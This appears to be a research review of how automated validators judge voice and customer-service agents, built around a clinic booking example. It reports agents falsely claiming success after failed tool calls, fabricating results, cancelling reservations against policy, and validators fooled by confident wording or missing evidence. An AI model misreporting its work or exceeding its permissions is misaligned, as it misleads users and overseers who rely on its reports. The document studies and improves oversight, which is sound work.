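One view is that the validator should fail every departure from the instructions. The operator is responsible for the agent and may have reasons not given to the agent, such as a past complaint or a regulator's ruling. Strict verdicts are also more consistent, because the validator doesn't have to estimate whether a departure helped. An operator who wants flexibility can write it into the instructions.

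The other view is that an agent should depart from its instructions when they serve the user badly. *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a study of a voice agent that asked 16 people about their daily routines to find time for a walk. Fixed states and rules controlled what the agent tried to do at each turn. In later interviews, participants made 29 remarks about how natural the conversation felt, more than on any other topic, but they also made 14 about how narrowly the agent pursued its goal and 12 about how it repeated itself when they pushed back. One participant told it many times that they didn't need its help, and it kept suggesting times. The researchers recommend that agents negotiate and give way when users set limits.

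Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, found a similar preference among 31 people who each talked to five health-coaching agents. About two-thirds gave their top ranking to an agent that mixed questions with timely suggestions. Agents that mostly asked questions before recommending anything did worse, and 58–71% of their conversations were forced to end, compared with 16–19% for the mixed style. But users also disliked a pleasant style when the agent didn't understand their goals or give relevant advice, which is a reason for caution about an agent that drops useful steps to sound friendly.

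These studies are better evidence for writing flexible instructions than for letting agents break strict ones. The rigid routine agent followed its designers' instructions, and the coaching agents differed because their designers gave them different prompts and rules for steering the conversation. Neither study compared an agent that followed an instruction with one that broke it. Srinivas and colleagues also found that a language model's ratings were a poor substitute for users' own on subjective questions. A validator is therefore poorly suited to judging whether a user was better off without a required step.

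The strict view is the better default for a validator. The operator can add an exception, such as "If the patient declines twice, stop offering times," and an agent that stops will then pass. Without such an exception, the validator should report the departure and let the operator decide whether to change the instruction.

### Evidence of a tension between coverage and naturalness

*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator may have to choose between covering everything and holding a natural conversation. In the study, a voice agent interviewed 30 people with suspected cognitive impairment about roughly 30 topics, such as memory, language and movement. For half of the people, the agent received the scripts for every topic at once. For the other half, it received one script at a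 time and had to output "move on to next topic" to get the next.

| | All scripts at once | One script at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agent turns | 49 | 66 |
| Median length of the interview | 39 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Coverage of topics | Higher | Lower |
| Important symptoms never discussed (median rate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Symptoms present that the agent's interview identified | 78.7% | 87.6% |
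| User satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

With one script at a time, the agent asked more clarifying questions, repaired misunderstandings better, and covered fewer topics in more depth than it did with all the scripts. The numbers are small, with only 19 people completing the satisfaction survey. The difference in undiscussed symptoms was not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for the symptoms identified overlap. A language model labelled the agents' turns for topic coverage, and people checked its labels on only five interviews.

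The researchers found that coverage was lower because the agent mishandled the phrase that brought up the next script. Sometimes it failed to output the phrase and got stuck on a topic. At other times it repeated the phrase and skipped several topics. A validator that read only the conversation might well conclude that the agent had put rapport ahead of coverage, since it seemed patient and attentive but never asked about sleep. Checking the log for a missing or repeated phrase would show that the agent had instead failed to move through the scripts correctly.

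The study also makes the clinic's double question harder to interpret. The agent with all the scripts often asked several questions in one turn, even on different topics. In one turn, it asked about changes in empathy and whether the patient had become more open to scams. The researchers say this made the conversation less natural and gave people less chance to answer. An agent that breaks a one-question rule may therefore be working through its list at the expense of naturalness.

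Overall scores can be just as misleading. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests of voice agents, none of the 12 systems scored above 0.5 for both accuracy and user experience. Among systems that chain speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, the more accurate ones scored worse on experience, but the differences in experience came almost entirely from the timing of replies. The three most accurate of these systems took more than 5 seconds on average to respond in turns with a tool call, while the two with the best experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds. The scores therefore don't show whether any agent dropped an instruction to make the conversation flow better.

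None of these studies isolates the cause of a missed instruction. Doing so would require running the same agent through the same calls with the step alone, then with a plain reminder added, and then with a sentence giving the step priority, and checking compliance each time with a program or human readers. Mittal's experiment comes closest on method, but it tests single responses and combines the reminder with other changes. The share of agents' instruction failures that are actually trades for fluency is therefore unknown.

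### How validators hide or create trades

A validator can hide a departure from an instruction by excusing it as natural conversation. *DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) uses one model to split instructions into separate requirements and another to judge whether a response meets them. For conversations, it prompts the second model to "balance instruction following with conversational naturalness". It gives the first model a similar direction, so a strict instruction could become a looser requirement before the judging starts.

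The system also accepts other phrasings for content requirements but requires numbers to be exact. If a response must include the value 42, "approximately 42" passes when the requirement is classified as content but fails when it is classified as numerical. The other three types are format, style and logic, and none is specifically for exact wording. The clinic's cancellation rule would probably count as content, perhaps with separate requirements for the numbers. "There's a small charge" could then fail for leaving out the $40, but "If you cancel less than 24 hours ahead, there's a $40 fee" could pass, even though the clinic asked for the rule word for word.

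Basta and Kaafar chose these standards to match how people judge instructions in general, and some evidence supports the match. On 200 single responses, the share of requirements that the system marked as met differed from the human share by less than 10 percentage points on average. However, two judges can report similar shares while disagreeing about which requirements were met. For conversations, the system scored 80 simulated scam calls, but there were no human labels to compare with its scores, so the effect of telling a validator to balance instructions with naturalness is untested.

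A validator can also be too lenient without any such direction. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of making models write about a chosen concept. The researchers and a language model both rated about 1,200 short texts from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.620 for fluency but 0.456 for following the instruction. In 176 cases, nearly half of all disagreements on instruction following, the researchers rated the text as only weakly related to the instruction and the model rated it as strongly related.

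Many of these texts were fluent and on topic but didn't do what the prompt asked. For example, a model told to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief". The human raters considered this a failure, presumably because they expected an explanation of a particular belief, but the instruction is vague enough that the validator's reading is defensible. A clinic can avoid such disputes by stating in the validator's prompt what counts as following each instruction. The trade-off in the study's title differs from the clinic's. It arose mainly when the researchers altered a model's internal activity to force a concept into the text, which often made the model repeat itself.

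Validators can also create trades, in two ways. First, if a validator's prompt mentions a balance between instructions and naturalness, the validator may mislabel ordinary failures as trades. An operator who counts these labels will find many trades, whatever actually caused the failures.

The second way affects the agents. Suppose the clinic picks the prompt with the highest average of its instruction and naturalness scores. Reading the rule word for word scores 1.0 for instructions and 0.6 for naturalness, for an average of 0.8. A smooth paraphrase scores 0.8 for instructions from a lenient validator and 1.0 for naturalness, for an average of 0.9. The clinic would choose the prompt that leads to paraphrasing, and a developer who trained an agent on these scores would also train it to paraphrase.

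To avoid both problems, the validator should judge each instruction by the standard the operator set for it, and score naturalness in a separate model call so that a high score can't offset a failure. Its report should describe how the agent departed from the instruction and mark the cause as "not tested". For the original call, the report would read, "Instruction 3, exact words required. The agent paraphrased the rule and left out the $40 fee. Cause not tested."

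## Why validators accept false claims of completion

In the original clinic call, the agent broke the fifth instruction by saying, "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:20," after the booking tool returned an error. This is a false success because the agent says the task is done when the record shows it is not. If the agent had said, "I'm sorry, that slot has just gone," the call would have been an honest failure. The patient would still have no appointment, but would know to keep looking. False success also differs from corrupt success, where the agent breaks a rule but the outcome is correct.

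### How often agents falsely claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a June 2026 study by Laksh Advani, measured false success in 9,876 customer-service conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Eight models played the agent, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's final-state check failed 1,730 of the conversations, and Advani classified these by matching the agent's last message against two sets of text patterns. A message counted as false success if it matched only the patterns for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". It counted as honest failure if it matched only the patterns for transfers to a human and admissions such as "I cannot" and "unable to process". Messages that matched both sets or neither counted as ambiguous.

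| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail conversations combined and 0.4% of all telecom conversations. It made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

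In telecom, the simulated user can check for itself whether the agent's fix worked, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is a single domain with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from those in other domains in many ways. If the explanation is right, a clinic could get some of the same protection by texting patients only when the appointment exists in the database.

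To check the labels, human reviewers read 200 failed conversations, half from each of the two main categories, and agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86). This supports how the patterns sort closing messages, but the patterns don't check whether the agent did what it said. Suppose an airline agent breaks policy by cancelling a ticket, then says, "Your reservation has been cancelled." The claim is true, but the conversation fails the final-state check and the patterns label it a false success. The reviewers saw the whole conversation, but they were asked to classify how it closed, so they may have missed such cases.

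The final-state check can also pass conversations it should fail. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of benchmark checkers, found weaknesses in 57 of 146 τ²-bench tasks. In 33, the checker accepted a result that was nearly right, and in 24, the database comparison passed an agent that had done nothing. If a test uses the checker's results as the correct answers, a validator that correctly fails one of these conversations would be marked wrong.

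Advani also looked for false success in AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents work in simulated apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their wording doesn't need to be interpreted. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. They used older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes runs that stopped without a status. More recently, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6–26% of runs where tools malfunctioned, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained.

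### How well validators detect it

Advani tested five validators on 295 of the τ²-bench conversations, split roughly evenly between false successes, honest failures and true successes. A program turned each validator's verdict and confidence into a failure score, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.8 stayed 0.8. The results below are AUROCs, which give the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

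| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | Not tested | Not tested |

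None of the AUROCs exceeds 0.65, even for validators given the task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken and which the agent never saw. With about 100 conversations in each group, chance can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.08 in either direction, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing, and small differences between prompts mean little.

The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. The question was whether the agent had completed "the user's task". τ²-bench counts a correct refusal as a success, but a validator could reasonably mark a refused refund as not completed. Each such answer gives a true success a high failure score. But the task specification should have cleared up much of this confusion, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

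The models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), are also old, and much stronger ones now exist. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports better results on τ²-bench's retail tasks from having the agent's own model reread up to eight of the last messages, without access to the database. The model rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The share of all runs that were wrong but accepted fell from 57% to 21%.

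Those two rejection rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. *GAUGE* (2026) reports the same figure for a validator on failures that involve more than a conversation being cut short. Both tests cover failures in general, not just false claims, so their results aren't directly comparable with Advani's. The results suggest that validators can do better than 0.65, but the validator in the retail test still accepted 39% of the wrong results it reviewed. It also rejected results only after the agent had acted, so a rejection couldn't undo a mistaken refund.

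Using a newer model doesn't remove the problem either. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on τ-bench conversations, and the model misjudged roughly a quarter of the failed conversations and roughly a quarter of the successful ones.

### Whether confident language misleads validators

Advani argues that validators treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the validators rated conversations with claims of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than conversations with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Advani also compared failed conversations in which the agent claimed success with those in which it admitted failure. A perfect validator would give both the same failure score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The actual AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so validators usually gave the admitted failure the higher failure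 score.

This fits the explanation, but the tool calls could produce the same pattern. An agent that reports failure may have changed nothing in the database, while one that claims success may have made several changes, some of them wrong. A validator that scores only the amount of activity would also rate the second agent higher.

Two of the prompts help separate these possibilities. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and o3-mini's from 0.478 to 0.554, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's slightly. When the prompt left out everything the agent said, the best validator reached 0.605. If confident wording were the main problem, removing it should have helped much more. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 also covers these two prompts, so validators still favored the false successes when they couldn't read any of the agent's claims. They may have inferred success from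 the customer's messages, since customers who believe they have a booking tend to say thank you.

Advani tested this more directly by taking conversations in which the agent had failed and said so, and having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages as confident claims of success while leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, a message saying the agent was unable to process a refund became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." As validators, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 conversations (24%). Confident wording can therefore change a verdict, though it usually did not in this test.

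Advani presents AppWorld as further support. Its agents write no closing messages, and the three validators tested scored at most 0.54, apparently because they treated long sequences of tool calls as a sign of success. However, the test compared false successes only with honest failures. A validator that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would score 0.5, so the low scores don't show that validators miss false successes in AppWorld.

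The strongest evidence against the explanation that confident messages mislead validators comes from a randomized test of coding agents. Li took patches (proposed code changes) that 21 agents had written for 100 software issues. Each validator judged every patch in three conditions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. If the explanation is right, validators should accept more failed patches when they can read the agent's message about its work.

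| Validator | Change in failed patches accepted, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

These figures compare the agent's own message with no message on about 820 failed patches per validator, and they make a large average effect unlikely. The unrelated messages made no detectable difference either.

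This test is better evidence of cause than most of Advani's, but it may not apply to the clinic. The validator could see the whole patch, and the message only described what was already there. Submitting a patch also implies that the agent considers the work finished, so a message saying so adds little. In a booking call, "You're booked" may be the clearest statement of the outcome the validator reads. Li notes that the test doesn't rule out small effects, or effects from presenting a full record in other ways.

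A confident statement can also outweigh evidence that the validator is able to check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested validators that could investigate the agent's work and its environment. A single cue in the prompt, such as an earlier verdict, still overturned many of their correct verdicts on all five datasets. Some validators investigated further but used the extra work to justify the cue. The cue didn't come from the agent under review, so an agent's own claim could have a smaller effect.

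Validators may also accept a false claim because they never compare it with the record of the agent's actions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with 100 correct runs and 300 copies that each contained one fault. Four types of fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check, left the agent's reply unchanged. A validator based on Qwen2.5-14B that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

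When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 replies to which Mohammadi had added an invented promise, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence. The model checked the agent's actions much more reliably than its statements. This result comes from one small model in a scripted setting, but it suggests that a prompt should explicitly ask whether the tool results support each claim in the agent's reply.

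### A text classifier as an alternative

Advani also trained a simple text classifier that counts words and two-word phrases and learns which are typical of false successes. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for an LLM validator.

The study then compared the two methods for choosing conversations for human review. When each flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best validator caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. If a clinic had 1,000 calls with 70 false successes, a classifier this good would flag 100 calls, catching about 50 of the false successes and missing about 20.

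The published comparison tested the validator and the classifier on sets with very different shares of false successes. The validator flagged 10% of conversations and 58% of its flags were correct, so its correct flags made up 5.8% of all conversations in its test. If these were 13% of the false successes, then false successes must have made up about 45% of that test. The same calculation gives about 7% for the classifier's test. Even a perfect method that flagged 10% of the conversations in the validator's test could have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

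By a rough conversion, the validator would have a catch rate of about 16% on the classifier's mix of conversations, and about 11% of its flags would be correct. On these estimates the classifier is still far ahead, even on false alarms, where the published figures favor the validator.

But the way the labels were made gives the classifier an advantage. By definition, every false success contains a confident phrase and no admission of failure, while the true successes include correct refusals and transfers. A classifier can partly separate the two groups by phrasing alone, without any information about whether a booking exists. Advani found that removing the 30 most useful phrases barely changed the result, and that the classifier scored 0.924 without the closing messages and 0.934 with only those messages. The signal therefore isn't confined to a few words, but a conversation that leads to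 a correct refusal probably reads differently from the start, so the classifier may still be relying on phrasing.

The classifier also transfers poorly between domains. Versions trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged 0.66 to 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest version to between 0.79 and 0.83. A clinic could get such examples by comparing calls with its appointment database, but it could check every call that way and wouldn't need the classifier to find missing bookings. A classifier is more useful where checking the outcome is slow or expensive, for example when someone has to phone another company to confirm a booking.

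### When the deciding evidence is missing

A validator can't find a false claim if its input lacks the evidence against it. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) studied this with agents that operate desktop software, comparing human verdicts on 120 completed tasks with those of two automated methods. A program that inspected the software's state agreed with people on 113 tasks, while an LLM validator that read the agent's actions and selected screenshots agreed on 95.

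In one example, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighboring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error immediately. In another example, the decisive error message was in a terminal, where a screenshot shows only part of the output.

Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the validator's 25 errors were false passes. They also left out tasks that a program couldn't check reliably, which favors the programs. The programs needed a round of automated repairs to do this well, and before it they agreed with people on only 85.2% of the 120 tasks. One program looked for photo tags in the wrong database and wrongly failed 4 of 10 requirements, while an LLM validator correctly passed all 10. A clinic that relies on a final-state check should test the check too, for example on a few bookings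 made by hand.

Missing evidence can lead validators to pass failed runs and to fail successful ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps, and people labeled each run as a success or a failure. The researchers tested six judging methods with five models each, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. In one run, the agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it. Validators passed the run because the text was on the screen. In another, the agent added songs to a queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result and validators failed the run even though it had succeeded.

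Validator models tended to err in different directions. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the validator, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. The researchers' own simple method was 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate when it used up to 48 screenshots from the run instead of only the last one.

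A booking agent's transcript without tool results leaves the same kind of gap as a missing screenshot. When the results are included and the question is narrow, validators can do very well. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, two LLM validators each agreed with a program on 96 of 97 checks of whether the agent had made exactly the right changes. The program could also be wrong, so this measures agreement, not accuracy. The task was also much more specific than deciding whether a whole conversation had succeeded.

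*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) narrows the question in a similar way for agents that say they have read a set of files. A program lists the files whose contents the agent received, and the validator compares this list with the agent's report. The clinic could use a program to extract the booking tool's last result, then ask the validator, "Does this result confirm the time the agent gave the patient?" In the original call, the tool returned an error, so the answer is no, however confident the agent sounded.

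## What a stronger or better-informed validator changes

An operator whose validator makes mistakes can switch to a stronger model or give the current one more information. Either change can affect three properties:

- Repeatability: the validator gives the same verdict when it judges the same conversation again.
- Validity: the verdict measures what the operator wants to know, such as whether the agent followed its instructions.
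- Strictness: how readily the validator fails a conversation, whether or not the conversation deserves it.

A validator that passes every clinic call is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts contain no information. One that fails every call catches every missing appointment and is just as useless. Comparing two failure rates exposes both:

gap = share of bad conversations failed − share of good conversations failed

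Both of these validators have a gap of 0, and a perfect one has a gap of 100 percentage points. A stricter validator fails more of both the good and the bad conversations, so the gap grows only if the failure rate rises more among the bad ones.

In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a validator running on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of 400 runs. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones, so the gap between the two rates was about zero. Its explanations were more informative than its verdicts, because when it flagged a faulty run, it named the right step 75% of the time.

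Repeatability also depends on the software that runs the model. Mohammadi repeated one test two months later with the same model and a newer version of that software. A validator that read only the agent's reply gave the same verdict on 289 of the 400 runs, while one that checked every step did so on 392. An operator should therefore retest a validator after a software update, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

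### Four ways to score the same conversations

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a November 2026 study by Sungbin Im, compares four scorers on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench. The conversations cover 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini as the agent.

| Scorer | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Final-state check | The correct database state and the list of required actions |
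| Validator | The customer's scenario and the transcript, with tool calls |
| Validator with policy | The same, plus the company's full policy document |
| Change rule | Whether the task called for a database change, and whether one occurred |

The change rule, which uses no language model, passes a conversation if a change was expected and occurred, or if none was expected and none occurred. Both validators ran on GPT-4.1-mini and judged each conversation twice. A conversation passed if either verdict was a pass.

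The validator without the policy gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2%. A validator that passed everything would have agreed on 53.4%. The validator without the policy passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the check failed (92.3%) and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed. These counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.07.

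The validator's leniency also explains much of its repeatability. It passed about 96% of conversations, and at that rate two verdicts would match about 90% of the time by chance.

Im illustrates the disagreement with a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation anyway. The scorers treat the conversation as follows:

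- The final-state check fails it because the reservation should still exist.
- The validator passes it after reading a polite, smooth conversation.
- The change rule fails it and labels it a "premature commitment", meaning that the agent changed the database when the task called for no change.

The study doesn't give the policy-aware validator's verdict on this conversation, but the validator passed all 11 forbidden changes that human reviewers confirmed in a sample.

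For that sample, Im and a colleague each labeled 120 conversations without seeing the scorers' verdicts. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the final labels, with the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last two columns are shares of all conversations.

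| Scorer | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changes | False passes (request) | False fails (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Validator | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Validator with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Change rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

Adding the policy produced a small, statistically significant improvement on the first question and none on the other two. The validators' input was missing parts of long tool results and transcripts, which affected 57 of the 120 conversations. Rerunning both validators on the full text made no significant difference, so the missing text doesn't explain these results.

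The change rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because a conversation counted as one only if the database changed when the task called for no change, and the rule fails every such conversation. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the reviewers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a change. The final-state check marked 40 of these as failures, the change rule 24, and the two validators 8 and 9. In 25 of the 29 cases that the rule missed, the agent made a change when one was due but got the details or timing wrong. In the clinic example, the rule would pass a booking for the wrong day.

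The rule also requires knowing in advance whether a request should lead to a change. In τ²-bench, the answer key supplies this. Im suggests that a live service could specify it for each type of request. That would work for a question about parking, but it would be much harder for a cancellation, where the right answer depends on the policy.

### Human disagreement about the policy

The two reviewers found policy compliance the hardest question. In the first round, they agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of conversations (kappa 0.686), but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65.0% (kappa 0.317). They then met and adopted a narrower standard, under which an agent complied if the final state was acceptable, even if it had made and corrected a mistake. When they independently relabeled policy compliance, they agreed on 74.2% of conversations, but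 kappa fell slightly to 0.306.

Kappa didn't rise because both reviewers now answered "compliant" more often, which made chance agreement more likely. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the expected chance agreement:

E = (A − κ) / (1 − κ)

This was about 49% in the first round and 63% in the second, so nearly all of the improvement in agreement could be due to chance. The reviewers settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

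No scorer judged policy compliance better than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would have matched the final labels on 68.8% of conversations. This could mean that the scorers can't judge compliance, or that the labels are too uncertain to show whether they can. The results for the other two questions are firmer, because the main differences between scorers remained when Im used only the labels on which both reviewers had independently agreed.

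The reviewers' narrower standard may also allow errors that matter to an operator. For example, a clinic agent might open a patient's record before asking for the date of birth, then notice its mistake and ask. The final state is acceptable, but the agent has already broken the clinic's first instruction.

### A stronger model with and without the policy

Im then had two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the full text of the same 120 conversations. In the table, "fully correct" means the final labels were positive on all three questions. The last column is the gap between the share of wrong decisions that the scorer failed and the share of fully correct conversations it failed.

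| Scorer | Wrong decisions failed (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 7 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 6 | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 51 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
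| Change rule | 24 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| Final-state check | 40 | 0 | 9 | 59 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the weaker models. It was also stricter, but its rejections increased much more among the wrong decisions than among the correct conversations. It still passed more than half of the forbidden changes, and its agreement with the human labels was not significantly higher than the change rule's on any measure Im compared.

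With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also failed 73% of the fully correct conversations, up from 20%. The share of wrong decisions it failed rose by less, from 64% to 96%, so the gap between the two rates fell from 44 to 23 points.

The gap tends to shrink for any validator that fails almost everything, so this fall may exaggerate the harm. A measure from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d-prime"), partly allows for this:

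d′ = z(share of bad conversations failed) − z(share of good conversations failed)

Here, z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Sol's d′ is about 1.20 without the policy and 1.17 with it. By this measure, Sol distinguished good conversations from bad ones about equally well in both tests, and the policy mainly lowered its threshold for failing a conversation.

Suppose the clinic has 100 calls, 10 of which are bad, and its validator fails good and bad calls at the same rates as Sol. Without the policy, the validator would fail about 24 calls, including 6 of the bad ones. With the policy, it would fail about 75, including nearly all 10. The clinic would find three or four more bad calls but would have to review about 50 more calls. The real figures would differ, because Im chose the sample partly by how the scorers disagreed.

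The study doesn't report why Sol rejected the 40 conversations that reviewers had labeled correct. Some may contain real procedural violations that the reviewers excused because the final state was acceptable. Cao and colleagues found such violations in many runs with a correct final state. Reading Sol's reasons for those 40 verdicts would help show whether the validator was unreasonable or the labels were too generous.

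A policy's wording affects verdicts, as well as its presence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four validators on agents' actions under policies that had been reworded without changing their content. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Unambiguous cases accounted for 18–43% of all changed verdicts, so borderline conversations explain only part of the effect. Editing a policy for clarity is therefore likely to change some verdicts even if the agent behaves as before.

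### An over-strict validator with narrow questions

Mishra and colleagues found a similar problem with a validator that judged only one rule at a time. They trained models to pose as customers and lead a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. During training, an LLM validator helped check the other four. These required the agent to mention available upgrades, suggest a return flight where appropriate, get confirmation before changing a booking and keep internal pricing codes secret. The validator received the rule, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool evidence.

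When the researchers repeated its judgments on 50 conversations, more than 90% of the labels matched. Two of the researchers then independently labeled 208 cases and disagreed on only one (kappa 0.985). The remaining 207 show how far the validator was from their view:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Validator: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Validator: no violation | 4 | 44 |

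The validator flagged 77% of cases, while the researchers found violations in 20%. It caught 38 of the 42 violations (90% recall), but only about one flag in four was correct (24% precision). This is only slightly better than flagging every case, which would have given 20% precision and 100% recall. The gap between the validator's recall and its false positive rate was 17 points.

In Im's study, uncertain labels could explain some of the disagreement about policy. They are a much weaker explanation here because the two labelers almost always agreed, although both also co-wrote the paper.

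The errors also affected training, because the simulated customers earned rewards for violations that the validator reported. Under one training method, the customers became better at triggering false alarms. The validator's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the tool calls confirmed none of them.

Strictness varies greatly between set-ups. The GPT-4.1-mini validators in Im's study passed most bad conversations, while one in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people judged as failures.

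### Checking one rule at a time

The flight-booking study shows that giving a validator one rule at a time doesn't necessarily stop it from being too strict. Precision was 65% for the rule about upgrades, 18% for the one about internal pricing, 12% for return flights and 0% for confirmations. Unlike a single overall verdict, though, separate checks showed which rules the validator judged worst.

Mishra and colleagues replaced all four LLM checks with programs. The confirmation program looks for a tool call that changes a booking without the customer's explicit yes beforehand. Under these checks, the best simulated customers had found 11 broken rules instead of 12, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that the programs may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, a program that looks for certain words could miss an internal price revealed in an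 unusual way.

Small errors also add up when a conversation has to pass every check. In the desktop-software test by Wei and colleagues, the LLM validator matched human judgments on 92.2% of individual requirements but only 79% of whole tasks. If a clinic's validator judged each of five instructions correctly 92.2% of the time, with independent errors, it would judge all five correctly in about 67% of calls.

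Im recommends turning each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events and setting aside the clauses that need interpretation. The study didn't build or test these checks, which it describes as the main problem left open.

### Having a newer model write the checks

Stronger models could help write these programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model received a task's instructions and access to its environment, then wrote a program to decide whether any given solution was valid. The 222 tasks came from six benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and the researchers ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases.

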